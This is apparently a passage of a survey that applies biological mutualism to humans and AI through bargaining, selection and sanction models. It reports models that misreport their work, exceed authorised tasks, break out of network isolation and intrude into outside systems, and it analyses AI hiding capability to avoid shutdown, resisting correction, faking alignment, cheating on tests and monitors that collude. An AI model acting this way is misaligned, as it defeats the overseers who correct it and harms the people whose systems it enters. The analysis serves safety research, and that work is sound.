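The limit on independence shows only that a good agreement is possible. The agreement the two sides reach also depends on the AI's bargaining power, which includes its patience, speed and ability to commit to an offer. As that power nears its maximum, humans get only what they would have if bargaining failed, or the minimum that keeps their labour and institutions going, whichever is better for them.

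Suppose s is 5, humans would lose half their former welfare if bargaining failed, and keeping them working takes 5% of the resources. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then leave humans about 7.6% of the resources and half their former welfare, even if it could produce nothing without them. This combination may be rare, since an AI that depends completely on humans would probably not hold nearly all the bargaining power. But the AI's dependence and humans' bargaining power need not decline together. On Mohseni's illustrative path, humans need a third of the resources, so the limit on independence is about 0.67. The AI's bargaining power rises along the path, and humans fall below their former welfare when its independence is only about 0.34.

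Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The condition on independence held in 62.3% of them, but exchange alone left both sides better off in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

Rival AI systems would bid up the human share, like the two birds competing for the snake's nest in Noë and Hammerstein's example. The share would never exceed 1 − θ, because at that point the winning AI would do as well without humans. Humans might get less than that if other humans offered the same help for a smaller share.

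### When only care is left

Once independence reaches 1, humans add nothing to the AI's output, so every unit they keep is a loss to an AI that does not care about them. Mohseni then asks how large α has to be.

Consider an AI that holds all the bargaining power and needs no human help. If it gives humans a little more, it loses κ per unit of resources, weighted by 1 − α, and gains what the extra is worth to humans, weighted by α. Call that worth v, measured at the share h where humans are back to their former welfare. The AI goes beyond that share only if αv > (1 − α)κ, or

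α > κ / (κ + v).

In Mohseni's payoff function, v is s/e, or about 1.84 when human productivity, s, is 5. If s stays at 5, the required α rises from 0.73 at capability 5 to 0.96 at capability 50 and 0.996 at capability 500. If s instead rises in step with capability, the required α stays at 0.73.

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI rises without limit relative to its value to humans at the share h. Mohseni supports part of this premise with the argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That argument explains why an AI would keep wanting resources, but not why their value should keep rising relative to human needs. The payoff function also favours the result, because it caps human welfare at 1 but not the AI's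 output.

The required α depends heavily on the premise that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. In the parameter runs where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of failed bargaining were all high, the median required α was 0.984 with that premise and 0.511 without it. These numbers also depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs, so an α of 0.98 does not describe how well behaved any real system would have to be.

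### What the model assumes

The model implies the condition on independence. It also implies that humans' share shrinks, or at least does not grow, as the AI becomes more independent, as its bargaining power grows, or as failed bargaining becomes worse for humans. But Mohseni assumes that all three changes happen as AI becomes more capable, and that the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI produces.

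The most important of these assumptions is that independence grows. In the preprint, Mohseni describes two developments that would end the AI's dependence: systems that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. More capable AI makes both more plausible, but the dependence need not end if new tasks for humans keep appearing. Mohseni does not measure how independent current systems are, but recommends tracking this separately from capability.

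Growing independence also does not by itself rule out an agreement that benefits both sides. When w is small, the condition is equivalent to s × (1 − θ) > 1, so it depends on the gain in human productivity (s) multiplied by the human contribution (1 − θ). If the contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.04 while productivity rises from 5 to 50, the product stays at 2 and an agreement remains possible. Mohseni accepts that growth makes humans cheaper to support, but replies that they will always need some land, food and energy. Rising productivity can therefore postpone the limit for a long time, but it makes no difference once independence reaches 1.

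Partnerships between very unequal partners in biology can last when the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, so they don't necessarily count against Mohseni. Mitochondria, for example, have lived inside larger cells for a very long time, and those cells still need them. But one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated species can also last because the stronger partner controls their reproduction. If humans survived on those terms, AI would control human reproduction, which is not what the optimists have in mind.

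The transition adds a problem of trust, because humans who can still stop AI development might do so if they expected worse terms later, even when both sides could gain by continuing. A promise of good terms would solve this only if it still bound the AI after the AI had become stronger. Partial alignment doesn't necessarily help. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans wastefully halted development in 65% of the later situations when α was 0 and in 86% when it was 0.8. The more caring AI had given them a better initial agreement, so they had more to lose by going on. The wasteful halts disappeared only when α was above about 0.995.

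Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-aligned AI could do better by hiding its capability, as long as hiding it had little downside and usually worked. Humans then couldn't tell from concealment whether an AI was aligned.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) bases his hope for such jobs on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone for a task you do better yourself, because your time is worth more elsewhere. When he reposted the piece two years later, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain.

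In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The computing should go to engineering and the human should see the patient, although the AI is five times as productive at medicine. This works because computing is scarce and the human does not use any.

But a human does use energy and land. Suppose the resources that support the doctor for an hour could instead run extra computing equal to more than a tenth of the original amount. That extra computing would produce over $200 of engineering work, so an AI that did not care about her would gain more by taking the resources than by trading with her. Smith recognises this danger, and in the repost he favours limits on the energy and land that data centres can use. He also thinks the problem may not arise, because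 chips are so difficult and expensive to make that extra energy does not easily become extra computing.

Smith and Mohseni therefore disagree more about whether AI could put human resources to better use than about comparative advantage. Comparative advantage keeps independence, θ, below 1, but humans need their contribution, 1 − θ, to exceed the share that restores their former welfare. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that this ownership could end.

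### Contracts, freedom and law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They argue that present law puts humans and advanced AI in a prisoner's dilemma. A company has reason to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has reason to resist, so each side does best to disable the other first. Threatening the AI with penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe as the technology changed.

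Contracts could help because they allow many small exchanges that benefit both sides. Humans might supply computing power, for example, and receive a cure for a cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would not work, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But each side would lose future trade by destroying the other. If an AI gains 1 unit a year from trade and values each year at 95% of the one before, the trade is worth 20 units, and the AI would lose by seizing human property worth 15. If the yearly gain falls to 0.5, the trade is worth only 10, and the AI does better to seize the property.

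Mohseni's main objection is that the gains from trading with humans disappear as independence approaches 1. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think, but Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans. Contract rights might therefore make a dangerous period safer without making the partnership permanent.

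Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) makes the related argument that an AI wanting only paperclips could buy or make them openly if it could own property, while theft would risk its being shut down. Barnett assumes the AI is about as capable as a human. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that an AI may still gain by breaking the law, whatever the law allows. Owning property would get it more paperclips, but owning property and secretly releasing a pandemic might get it more still. Whether the law deters such an AI depends on how likely it is to be caught.

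Mohseni takes up another of Barnett's arguments, that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching human resources, humans keep what they had before AI, even though the mutualism has ended. Humans become worse off if the AI competes with them for land, energy or materials, even without violence. They may also value being able to correct the AI, and an AI with even a modest goal of its own has some reason to resist correction. In that case, the AI needs to care somewhat about humans, but it doesn't need to be near-perfectly aligned.

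Hanson's argument from law is strongest if AI systems use the same law to settle disputes with one another, because taking human property might then make their own less secure. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted what we want would in principle be far better for us than one that merely traded with us. This is probably true, but it does not show that trade under law would leave humans worse off than before. Mohseni's objection is more serious. Once humans have no leverage, someone else has to enforce the law, and if the enforcer is an AI, humans depend on how it treats them. Even an AI that did not care about humans might protect them to keep property secure in general. But Byrnes points out that capable AIs could agree among themselves to take what humans own.

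### Mutualism under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) is more optimistic about institutions. The preprint proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which humans and AI both develop while institutions keep the benefits mutual and make harmful changes reversible. It assumes that AI depends on humans for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission.

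The mathematical model tracks the physical, psychological and social condition of humans and AI systems, and how far the AI has developed. Chakraborty proves that the model settles into a single stable state if the forces restraining change, including governance, are stronger than the mutual benefits amplifying it. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet. However, the proof does not show that humans do well in that state. The equations also move the system towards a single shared objective, which combines safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and subtracts conflict. They do not include an AI that gains by leaving humans less, which is the case that worries Mohseni.

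Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version of the model with 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for either side. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination. If the proof's condition for a single stable state had held, every starting point would have led to the same outcome, so the proof does not cover these simulations.

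In another comparison, a score for successful coexistence fell from 0.991 with moderate governance to 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not as measurements of real societies. They support the idea that governance matters, but they do not answer Mohseni, because Chakraborty assumes that the AI depends on humans and does not explain why that dependence would last.

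## Humans and AI: rewards and penalties that select among systems

Mohseni's bargaining model treats AI as a single party with a fixed degree of care for humans. In practice, developers build many AI systems, copy some widely and retire others. If they copy the systems that help humans, helpfulness can spread among AI systems much as nitrogen fixation spreads among rhizobia.

### What counts as fitness

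*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines it as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. By either definition, a model is fit if companies fund it, customers use it and developers build later versions from it.

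A penalty can therefore make cheating rarer without deterring any individual cheater. Yucca moths don't know that yuccas shed flowers crowded with eggs, but moths that lay too many eggs in a flower leave fewer descendants. Similarly, if a company retires a model that served people badly and builds the next one from a better model, the bad model's behavior becomes rarer even if the prospect of retirement never influenced it. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that natural selection need not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

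In their preprint *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model when selection would favour systems that help humans. Each individual in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. Copies that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed copy puts everything it earns into making more copies, while an aligned copy puts a fraction c of its earnings into a service to humans.

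### Rewards have to reach the helper

A lineage that makes humanity richer gains no advantage over its rivals if people then spend more on every kind of AI. All the lineages grow faster, but only the helper has given up c, so its share of the population shrinks. Symbionts that share a host face the same problem.

Helping can spread only if humans direct their rewards to the systems that help. In the model, humans reward an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The reward is worth B, measured as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Helping therefore raises a copy's expected reward by sB − (1 − s)B, and selection favours full alignment when

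(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

The term 2s − 1 measures targeting accuracy, and is 1 if humans always reward the right copies and 0 if they reward copies at random. If helping uses 10% of a copy's earnings and humans are right 90% of the time, the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of earnings. If they are right only 60% of the time, the minimum rises to 50%. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which helping evolves among relatives when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost.

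### Help only after failures

Humans might instead give no rewards in normal times and only help AI systems recover from failures that affect a whole lineage at once, such as a power shortage or a fault in the software that all its copies share. Helping humans then reduces the number of descendants a copy leaves in most generations, but the behavior can still spread because it insures the lineage against such failures.

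*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper, gives a simple example of why insurance matters. In 80% of generations the environment rewards copies for completing a task, and in the other 20% it rewards them for following a rule of conduct. A lineage whose copies all choose the task every time dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, while a lineage that divides its copies between the two survives.

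In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 2% of generations, helping uses 10% of a copy's earnings, and no lineage can recover by itself. Even if humans restore only the aligned copies and never make a mistake, selection favours a lineage in which just 20% of behaviour is aligned. That 20% is the failure rate divided by the share of earnings that helping uses.

For example, suppose a failure occurs in one of 50 generations. A fully self-directed lineage dies out in the failure. A fully aligned lineage survives it intact, but grows by 10% less than it could have in each of the other 49 generations. A lineage with 20% aligned behaviour loses four fifths of its copies in the failure but gives up only 2% of its growth in each normal generation, so it ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned lineage.

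Human mistakes lower the favoured share because some of the help then goes to copies that did not earn it. By the model's formula, the share falls to about 15% if humans are right 95% of the time and to about 8% if they are right 90%. At about 85.5% accuracy or less, selection favours no aligned behaviour.

The insurance also loses value if a lineage can repair itself. In the same example, once a lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide, selection favours zero alignment, however accurate humans are. A lineage might divert resources from helping to self-repair. If self-repair gives more protection per unit of resources, selection eliminates helping entirely rather than reducing it gradually. Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology, because a fixed amount of human help has to cover more copies.

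The mechanism requires humans to restore some copies in a lineage and not others, which seems unlikely after some kinds of failure. One repair to shared software would restore every copy that uses it, as Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in the paper. Aligned copies would then have no advantage over self-directed copies in the same lineage. Humans could still choose which lineages to repair, but that would reward the lineage's overall conduct rather than the conduct of each copy.

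### When penalties are too harsh

Humans can also directly change how much an AI system is copied. In Lo and Zhao's model of control, a penalty of 0.3 means a system judged to be self-directed leaves 30% fewer copies. In their example, being aligned reduces a lineage's growth by 10%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of aligned systems and 10% of self-directed ones. Merely appearing aligned reduces growth by 15% and spreading outside human control reduces it by 20%, but lineages that do either never incur the penalty. The table shows how many copies each kind of lineage leaves per generation, relative to an unpenalized self-directed lineage.

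| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely compliant | Only appears aligned | Outside human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuinely compliant systems do best only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Self-directed systems do best under a milder penalty. A harsher one favours systems that only appear aligned, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake. With a penalty of 0.9 and an error rate of 10%, these mistakes reduce compliant systems' growth by 9%.

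The range of penalties that work depends heavily on the error rate. If the other numbers stay the same, at an error rate of 5% every penalty above about 0.11 works, even a complete ban on copying. At 20%, the penalty has to be between about 0.16 and 0.28, and at 30% no penalty works. In this example, reducing errors therefore helps more than increasing the penalty.

The result also depends on the assumption that appearing aligned burdens a lineage more than being aligned. If it were less of a burden, no penalty could favour genuine compliance. Sharp and Foster found the same weakness in their model of hosts and microbes, where hosts lost control once symbionts could keep the trait that the host detected without cooperating. Fig trees are in a better position because a lone wasp can hardly make a fig produce seeds without pollinating it. This may be why harsher sanctions were associated with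 fewer cheats in the Panamanian figs.

Harris reaches the related conclusion that if an AI's fitness is the sum of its usefulness and its success in deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both. Harris suggests allocating computing resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This should help where such a task exists, but many services people want from AI are hard to score objectively, and a system can do well on a computational task without benefiting anyone.

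### Paying for good judgement

Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who make no effort can share the benefits. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who direct their help to aligned systems and those who help at random. In the example where help comes only after failures, if careful judges never make mistakes, more than about 71% of people must judge carefully before selection favours any aligned behaviour, because random helpers are right only half the time.

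If everyone benefits equally from alignment, careful judges do worse than everyone else no matter how common they are, and careful judging disappears. It can last only if careful judges keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people already judge carefully. A resident reef fish that chases a cleaner keeps enough of the benefit, but a yucca that punished its moths would not.

In the model, judging habits spread through human reproduction, over generations of 25 to 30 years. This poorly describes the companies and governments that now decide which systems to deploy, but the free-rider problem does not depend on inheritance. A company that pays for careful evaluation when its competitors do not may lose business to them long before a human generation has passed.

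### After controls end

Even effective penalties do not produce lasting alignment by themselves. Suppose the penalties end, humans help systems at random, and being aligned reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per generation. After 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage's size to a self-directed one's would fall to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰).

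The decline can also be slow enough to miss. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which humans stopped penalising self-directed systems but still mostly helped the right ones after failures. Averaged over the first human generation, at least 87% of behaviour was still aligned in each case. Selection favoured long-run levels of only 48%, 20% and 38%, but the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them. Someone checking during the first generation would probably have seen mostly aligned systems and might have concluded that controls were no longer necessary.

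Selection can only favour behaviour that already exists in the population. If no fully self-directed lineage survived the controls, the least aligned surviving lineage would take over instead. This limit on selection gives little protection if developers keep producing new variants.

### Monitors that are AI systems

Mohseni models the same problem with AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. When misaligned variants are rare, they spread if

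σ × q < x.

This repeats the opening calculation for a case where none of the return from helping goes specifically to the helper. The helper then does better by helping only if the penalty for not helping exceeds what helping uses up. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including the loss of customers or a developer's decision to retire the variant.

Suppose aligned variants give humans 20% of their resources, and monitors detect 60% of misaligned variants and take half of what they have. Misaligned variants then lose 30% on average, while aligned ones give up only 20%, so misaligned variants die out.

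If the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, and misaligned monitors report nothing, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. When they make up a quarter of the population, monitors detect only 45% of them. The average loss is 22.5%, which is still enough. When they make up 40%, detection falls to 36% and the average loss to 18%, so they keep spreading. The tipping point is

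1 − x / (σ × q₀),

where q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. In this example it is one third. Below it misaligned variants disappear, and above it they take over. Mediocre rhizobia in peas also escape sanctions by being common, although there the reason is that the plant cannot afford to starve most of its nodules.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. But a monitor can be unreliable without being misaligned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A monitor built by a different company might therefore be less independent than it looks.

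The invasion condition also leaves out false accusations. If monitors in the example wrongly penalised 30% of aligned variants, those variants would keep 68% of their resources on average, less than the 70% that misaligned ones keep. Misaligned variants would spread even though monitors caught 60% of them. Including false accusations brings the model closer to Lo and Zhao's, where the difference in how humans treat the two kinds of system matters more than the severity of the penalty.

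AI systems can also free ride on one another. If several of them care about humans, each would prefer that another give up the resources, so those that care less leave the giving to those that care more. The givers keep less and become a smaller part of the population. In Mohseni's model, one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources is enough to reduce human welfare to its former level or below.

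### Do AI systems inherit their behaviour?

Both models need behaviour to pass reliably from one generation to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent, which suggests that developers make rapid changes in similar directions. The study compared descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, so it does not show whether models inherit a tendency to help people.

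Rapid changes can overwhelm selection. Suppose, hypothetically, that penalties raise the aligned share of behaviour by 3 percentage points per generation, but retraining the surviving models for new tasks lowers it by 5. Alignment then falls by 2 points per generation, even though the penalties are working. Retraining could instead improve behaviour much faster than penalties do. Training can also pass on what a system has learned, as in the algorithms that *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls Lamarckian.

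AI systems that design their successors may weaken inheritance further, since a successor could have little in common with its parent. In Harris's model, fitness does not necessarily rise under these conditions. Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

### Do copies act independently?

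Lo and Zhao's insurance mechanism also requires copies in a lineage to choose independently, so that some help humans while others do not. But copies of one model might all behave alike in the same situation. In the extreme case Lo and Zhao consider, a whole lineage takes the same action in each generation, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With failures in 2% of generations and a 10% cost of helping, their formula implies that selection favours alignment only if humans target their help with more than 99.4% accuracy. The threshold is about 85.5% if copies act independently.

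Real systems probably fall between these extremes. In an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. This split shows that agents in the same evaluation can behave differently, but it doesn't show that each agent chose independently.

### Numbers nobody has measured

The thresholds in both models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Lo and Zhao have no record of the kind of failure they model, so they cannot estimate from data how often it happens. The 20% figure for aligned behaviour also changes with the length of time counted as a generation.

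In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned behaviour helps the human population to grow and self-directed behaviour harms it, so humans need a minimum share of aligned behaviour once AI is abundant. Lo and Zhao set that minimum anywhere from 10% to 90%. They tested 400,000 combinations of parameter values to see how often selection favoured enough alignment to meet it. With help only after failures and no self-repair, selection did so in 2.4% of the combinations.

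That figure mostly reflects the ranges they chose. More frequent failures, more accurate targeting, a lower cost of helping and a lower minimum each raised it to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and all four together raised it to 99.7%. Rewards in normal times also raised it, from the original 2.4% to 36.4% when a reward was worth 20% of a copy's earnings.

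## Humans and AI: who can sanction, and how contributions are judged

The selection models assume that humans can cut off AI systems that serve them badly, but they don't specify which humans. At present, mostly the companies that build the systems have this power.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns.

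OpenAI had also paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke out of its network isolation. Those dates come from an OpenAI document described in unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Anthropic postponed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

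Withholding a model from customers is a sanction in the biological sense only if it lowers the model's fitness. GPT-6.1 never reached customers, so OpenAI must have made fewer copies of it. But a company can keep a model for its own use, and Exame reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed doing this with their most capable systems. By Harris's definition of fitness, such a model could still be the fittest in the company if it helps to build the next one and passes on its behaviour. In that case, withholding it would protect the public without making the behaviour rarer.

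OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the announcement. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, so the fault persisted in the model family. However, the report compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be much better than GPT-6.1.

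A developer that withholds a model loses sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people. It has the same commitment problem as an employer whose lazy worker is still profitable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. unwire.hk reports that some employees of the two companies told Axios they feared management would put commercial interests first.

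The developer recovers part of the benefit, because a model that misreports its work also drives away customers. It recovers much less from preventing harm to outsiders, such as the governments whose websites OpenAI's agents accessed without authorisation, so those outsiders need someone else to act for them.

### Regulators and customers

Regulators can restrict access to a market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers that don't comply. A fine penalizes the company rather than the model, so it affects which models spread only if the company changes or retires the model concerned.

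Customers can leave one AI company for another. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for business customers, and that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the claim that it did better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the price. A business that can switch between similar products is like a reef fish that can choose among cleaning stations, while one that has built its software around a single model is closer to a resident fish with access to only one station.

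The threat of losing customers deters only the failures that customers notice. A client fish feels it when a cleaner fish bites, but a customer may never find out that a model left an obstacle out of its report. If the project fails, the customer may also blame the wrong party.

### When the provider leaves

Providers can end the relationship too. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also owns the developer of the rival Grok models. OpenAI was responding to who owned its customer, so this looks more like partner choice than a sanction for poor performance.

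AI models have a much weaker version of this power. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations in its chat app with persistently abusive users. A user can immediately start another conversation, so being cut off has little effect. The ability also gives Claude no leverage over Anthropic, because the company can remove it.

The reverse power, that of humans to correct an AI, may also depend on the stronger party's consent. Mohseni models an AI with nearly all the bargaining power and humans who value control as well as consumption. If no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control, humans stay as well off as before AI only if the AI's care for them, α, satisfies

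α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

Here c is the weight humans give to control, g is the value of the AI's own goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is the probability that humans with full control would use it to correct the AI. With c at 0.5 and g at 1, the AI needs an α of about 0.29 if humans would correct it a fifth of the time, and about 0.62 if they would correct it four fifths of the time. More effective oversight requires a more caring AI because the AI gives up more by accepting it. The required care does not grow with capability, since the goal's value has an upper limit.

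OpenAI and Anthropic do not need their present models' consent to stop training them. The formula describes what could happen after that changes.

### Who controls what the AI needs

Even when an AI depends on humans, not every human has leverage over it. In Mohseni's chokepoint result, an AI needs an input that any of several identical groups of people can supply. Each group states how much welfare it requires in return, and the AI gets the input from the group that requires the least.

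Suppose three regions can each provide enough electricity for an AI. Each had a welfare of 100 before AI and would have 50 without a deal. If the first asks for a welfare of 90, the second can ask for 85 and win the contract, and the third can then ask for 80. The bidding stops at 50, because a region gains nothing by winning at that level. All three end up at half their former welfare, even if the AI could do nothing without electricity. If their welfare without a deal were 40, 50 and 60, the winner would get at most 50, because the region that would have 50 without a deal would undercut any higher demand.

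The outcome changes if the three regions sell only as a bloc, because the AI then has no other seller. Whoever controls an input that the AI cannot buy elsewhere has leverage over it. Many proposals for governing AI rely on control of chips and data centres, which preserves leverage over AI, but only for the people who control the chips.

Mohseni also computed an example in which an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even with no care from the AI, the elite stays better off than before until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. For everyone else to maintain their former welfare, the AI's care (α) must be 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when its independence is 0.9. The population average hides some of this difference. At an independence of 0.5, average welfare rises above its former level once α reaches 0.73, while most people are still worse off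 than before.

The size of the gap depends on two assumptions. Mohseni gave the rest of the population less than half the elite's bargaining power, and assumed that they would lose 80% of their former welfare if bargaining failed, while the elite would lose 20%. If the rest had the elite's figures for both, they would need no care from the AI at an independence of 0.5. The chokepoint result gives a reason to expect the first assumption, because people who can replace one another are in a weak bargaining position, but it does not explain why they would lose four times the share of their welfare that the elite would.

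If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the model is the people who control it, and α is how much they care about everyone else. Most people's welfare would then still depend on how a small group treated them, even though the optimists who expect AI to stay subordinate would be right about AI.

Ordinary users are easy to replace. If a company has ten million subscribers, losing one reduces its subscription income by a ten-millionth, which gives it no reason to change, while losing a million at once reduces that income by a tenth. Users therefore need to coordinate to have leverage, and one way to do that is through a government. A developer that wants to sell in Europe cannot get permission elsewhere, so the European Commission has some leverage on behalf of several hundred million people. That leverage is limited by how much the European market is worth to developers,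 and it would shrink if they came to earn more from models they kept for their own use.

### Scores, self-reports and raters

Anyone who can sanction AI systems also has to know which system deserves a sanction. This can be hard to judge even when a single system works alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

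An invented example shows how the scoring of cheating affects a model's horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person a day. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than a day. If it counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than a day. Discarding the 20 cheated attempts gives a rate of 50% and a horizon of exactly one day. If the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a shift of this size can change the horizon a lot.

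The scoring rule also affects whether an AI system benefits from cheating. A system that gets credit without really solving the problem contributes less and may gain fitness, since companies fund and copy models with high scores. If testers count the attempt as a failure, the system gains nothing from it. This resembles what happened in Sharp and Foster's model when symbionts could stop cooperating but keep the trait that hosts detected. It differs from the problem of the shared nodule because the testers know which system did the work.

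Mohseni has a formula for an AI that cares about a measurable proxy for human welfare. If ψ is the proxy's fidelity, from 0 to 1, the AI bargains as if its care for humans were only

αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

An AI with an α of 0.9 acts as if its α were 0.82 when fidelity is 0.5, and 0.47 when fidelity is 0.1. Training a system to give more weight to its test scores therefore does little for people if the scores barely track what people need.

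Tests also become less informative if a model can recognise them. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It also found that, in some tests, the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores may therefore mean developers are losing ground. That is possible, but a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

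In Mohseni's model, an AI that hides its capability to avoid a halt benefits only if it loses less than (1 − η)V through the act of hiding, where V is what the AI gains by continuing and η is the chance that evaluators detect the concealment. If V is 10, raising η from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this limit from 5 to 1. Better detection can therefore discourage hiding, but only if the AI loses something through the act of hiding itself.

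An AI's contributions may be rated by a related AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, so the 26% could be too high. If the same model rated both months by the same standard, a constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the increase since February. People could estimate the bias by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

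### Work that two partners share

The closest parallel to a nodule with two strains is a dispute over credit for a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The enzyme system itself doesn't show who deserves the credit, much as a half-productive nodule doesn't show whether both strains are mediocre or one is idle.

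In one respect, credit for a joint discovery is harder to divide than credit for the nitrogen from a nodule that two strains share. Each strain's nitrogen adds to the total, so a perfect instrument could measure the two amounts separately. But if a discovery needed both the group's findings and Claude's analysis, each party can claim full credit, and the claims add up to 200%. An agreed rule, such as an equal split, may be fair, but it doesn't measure how much each party contributed.

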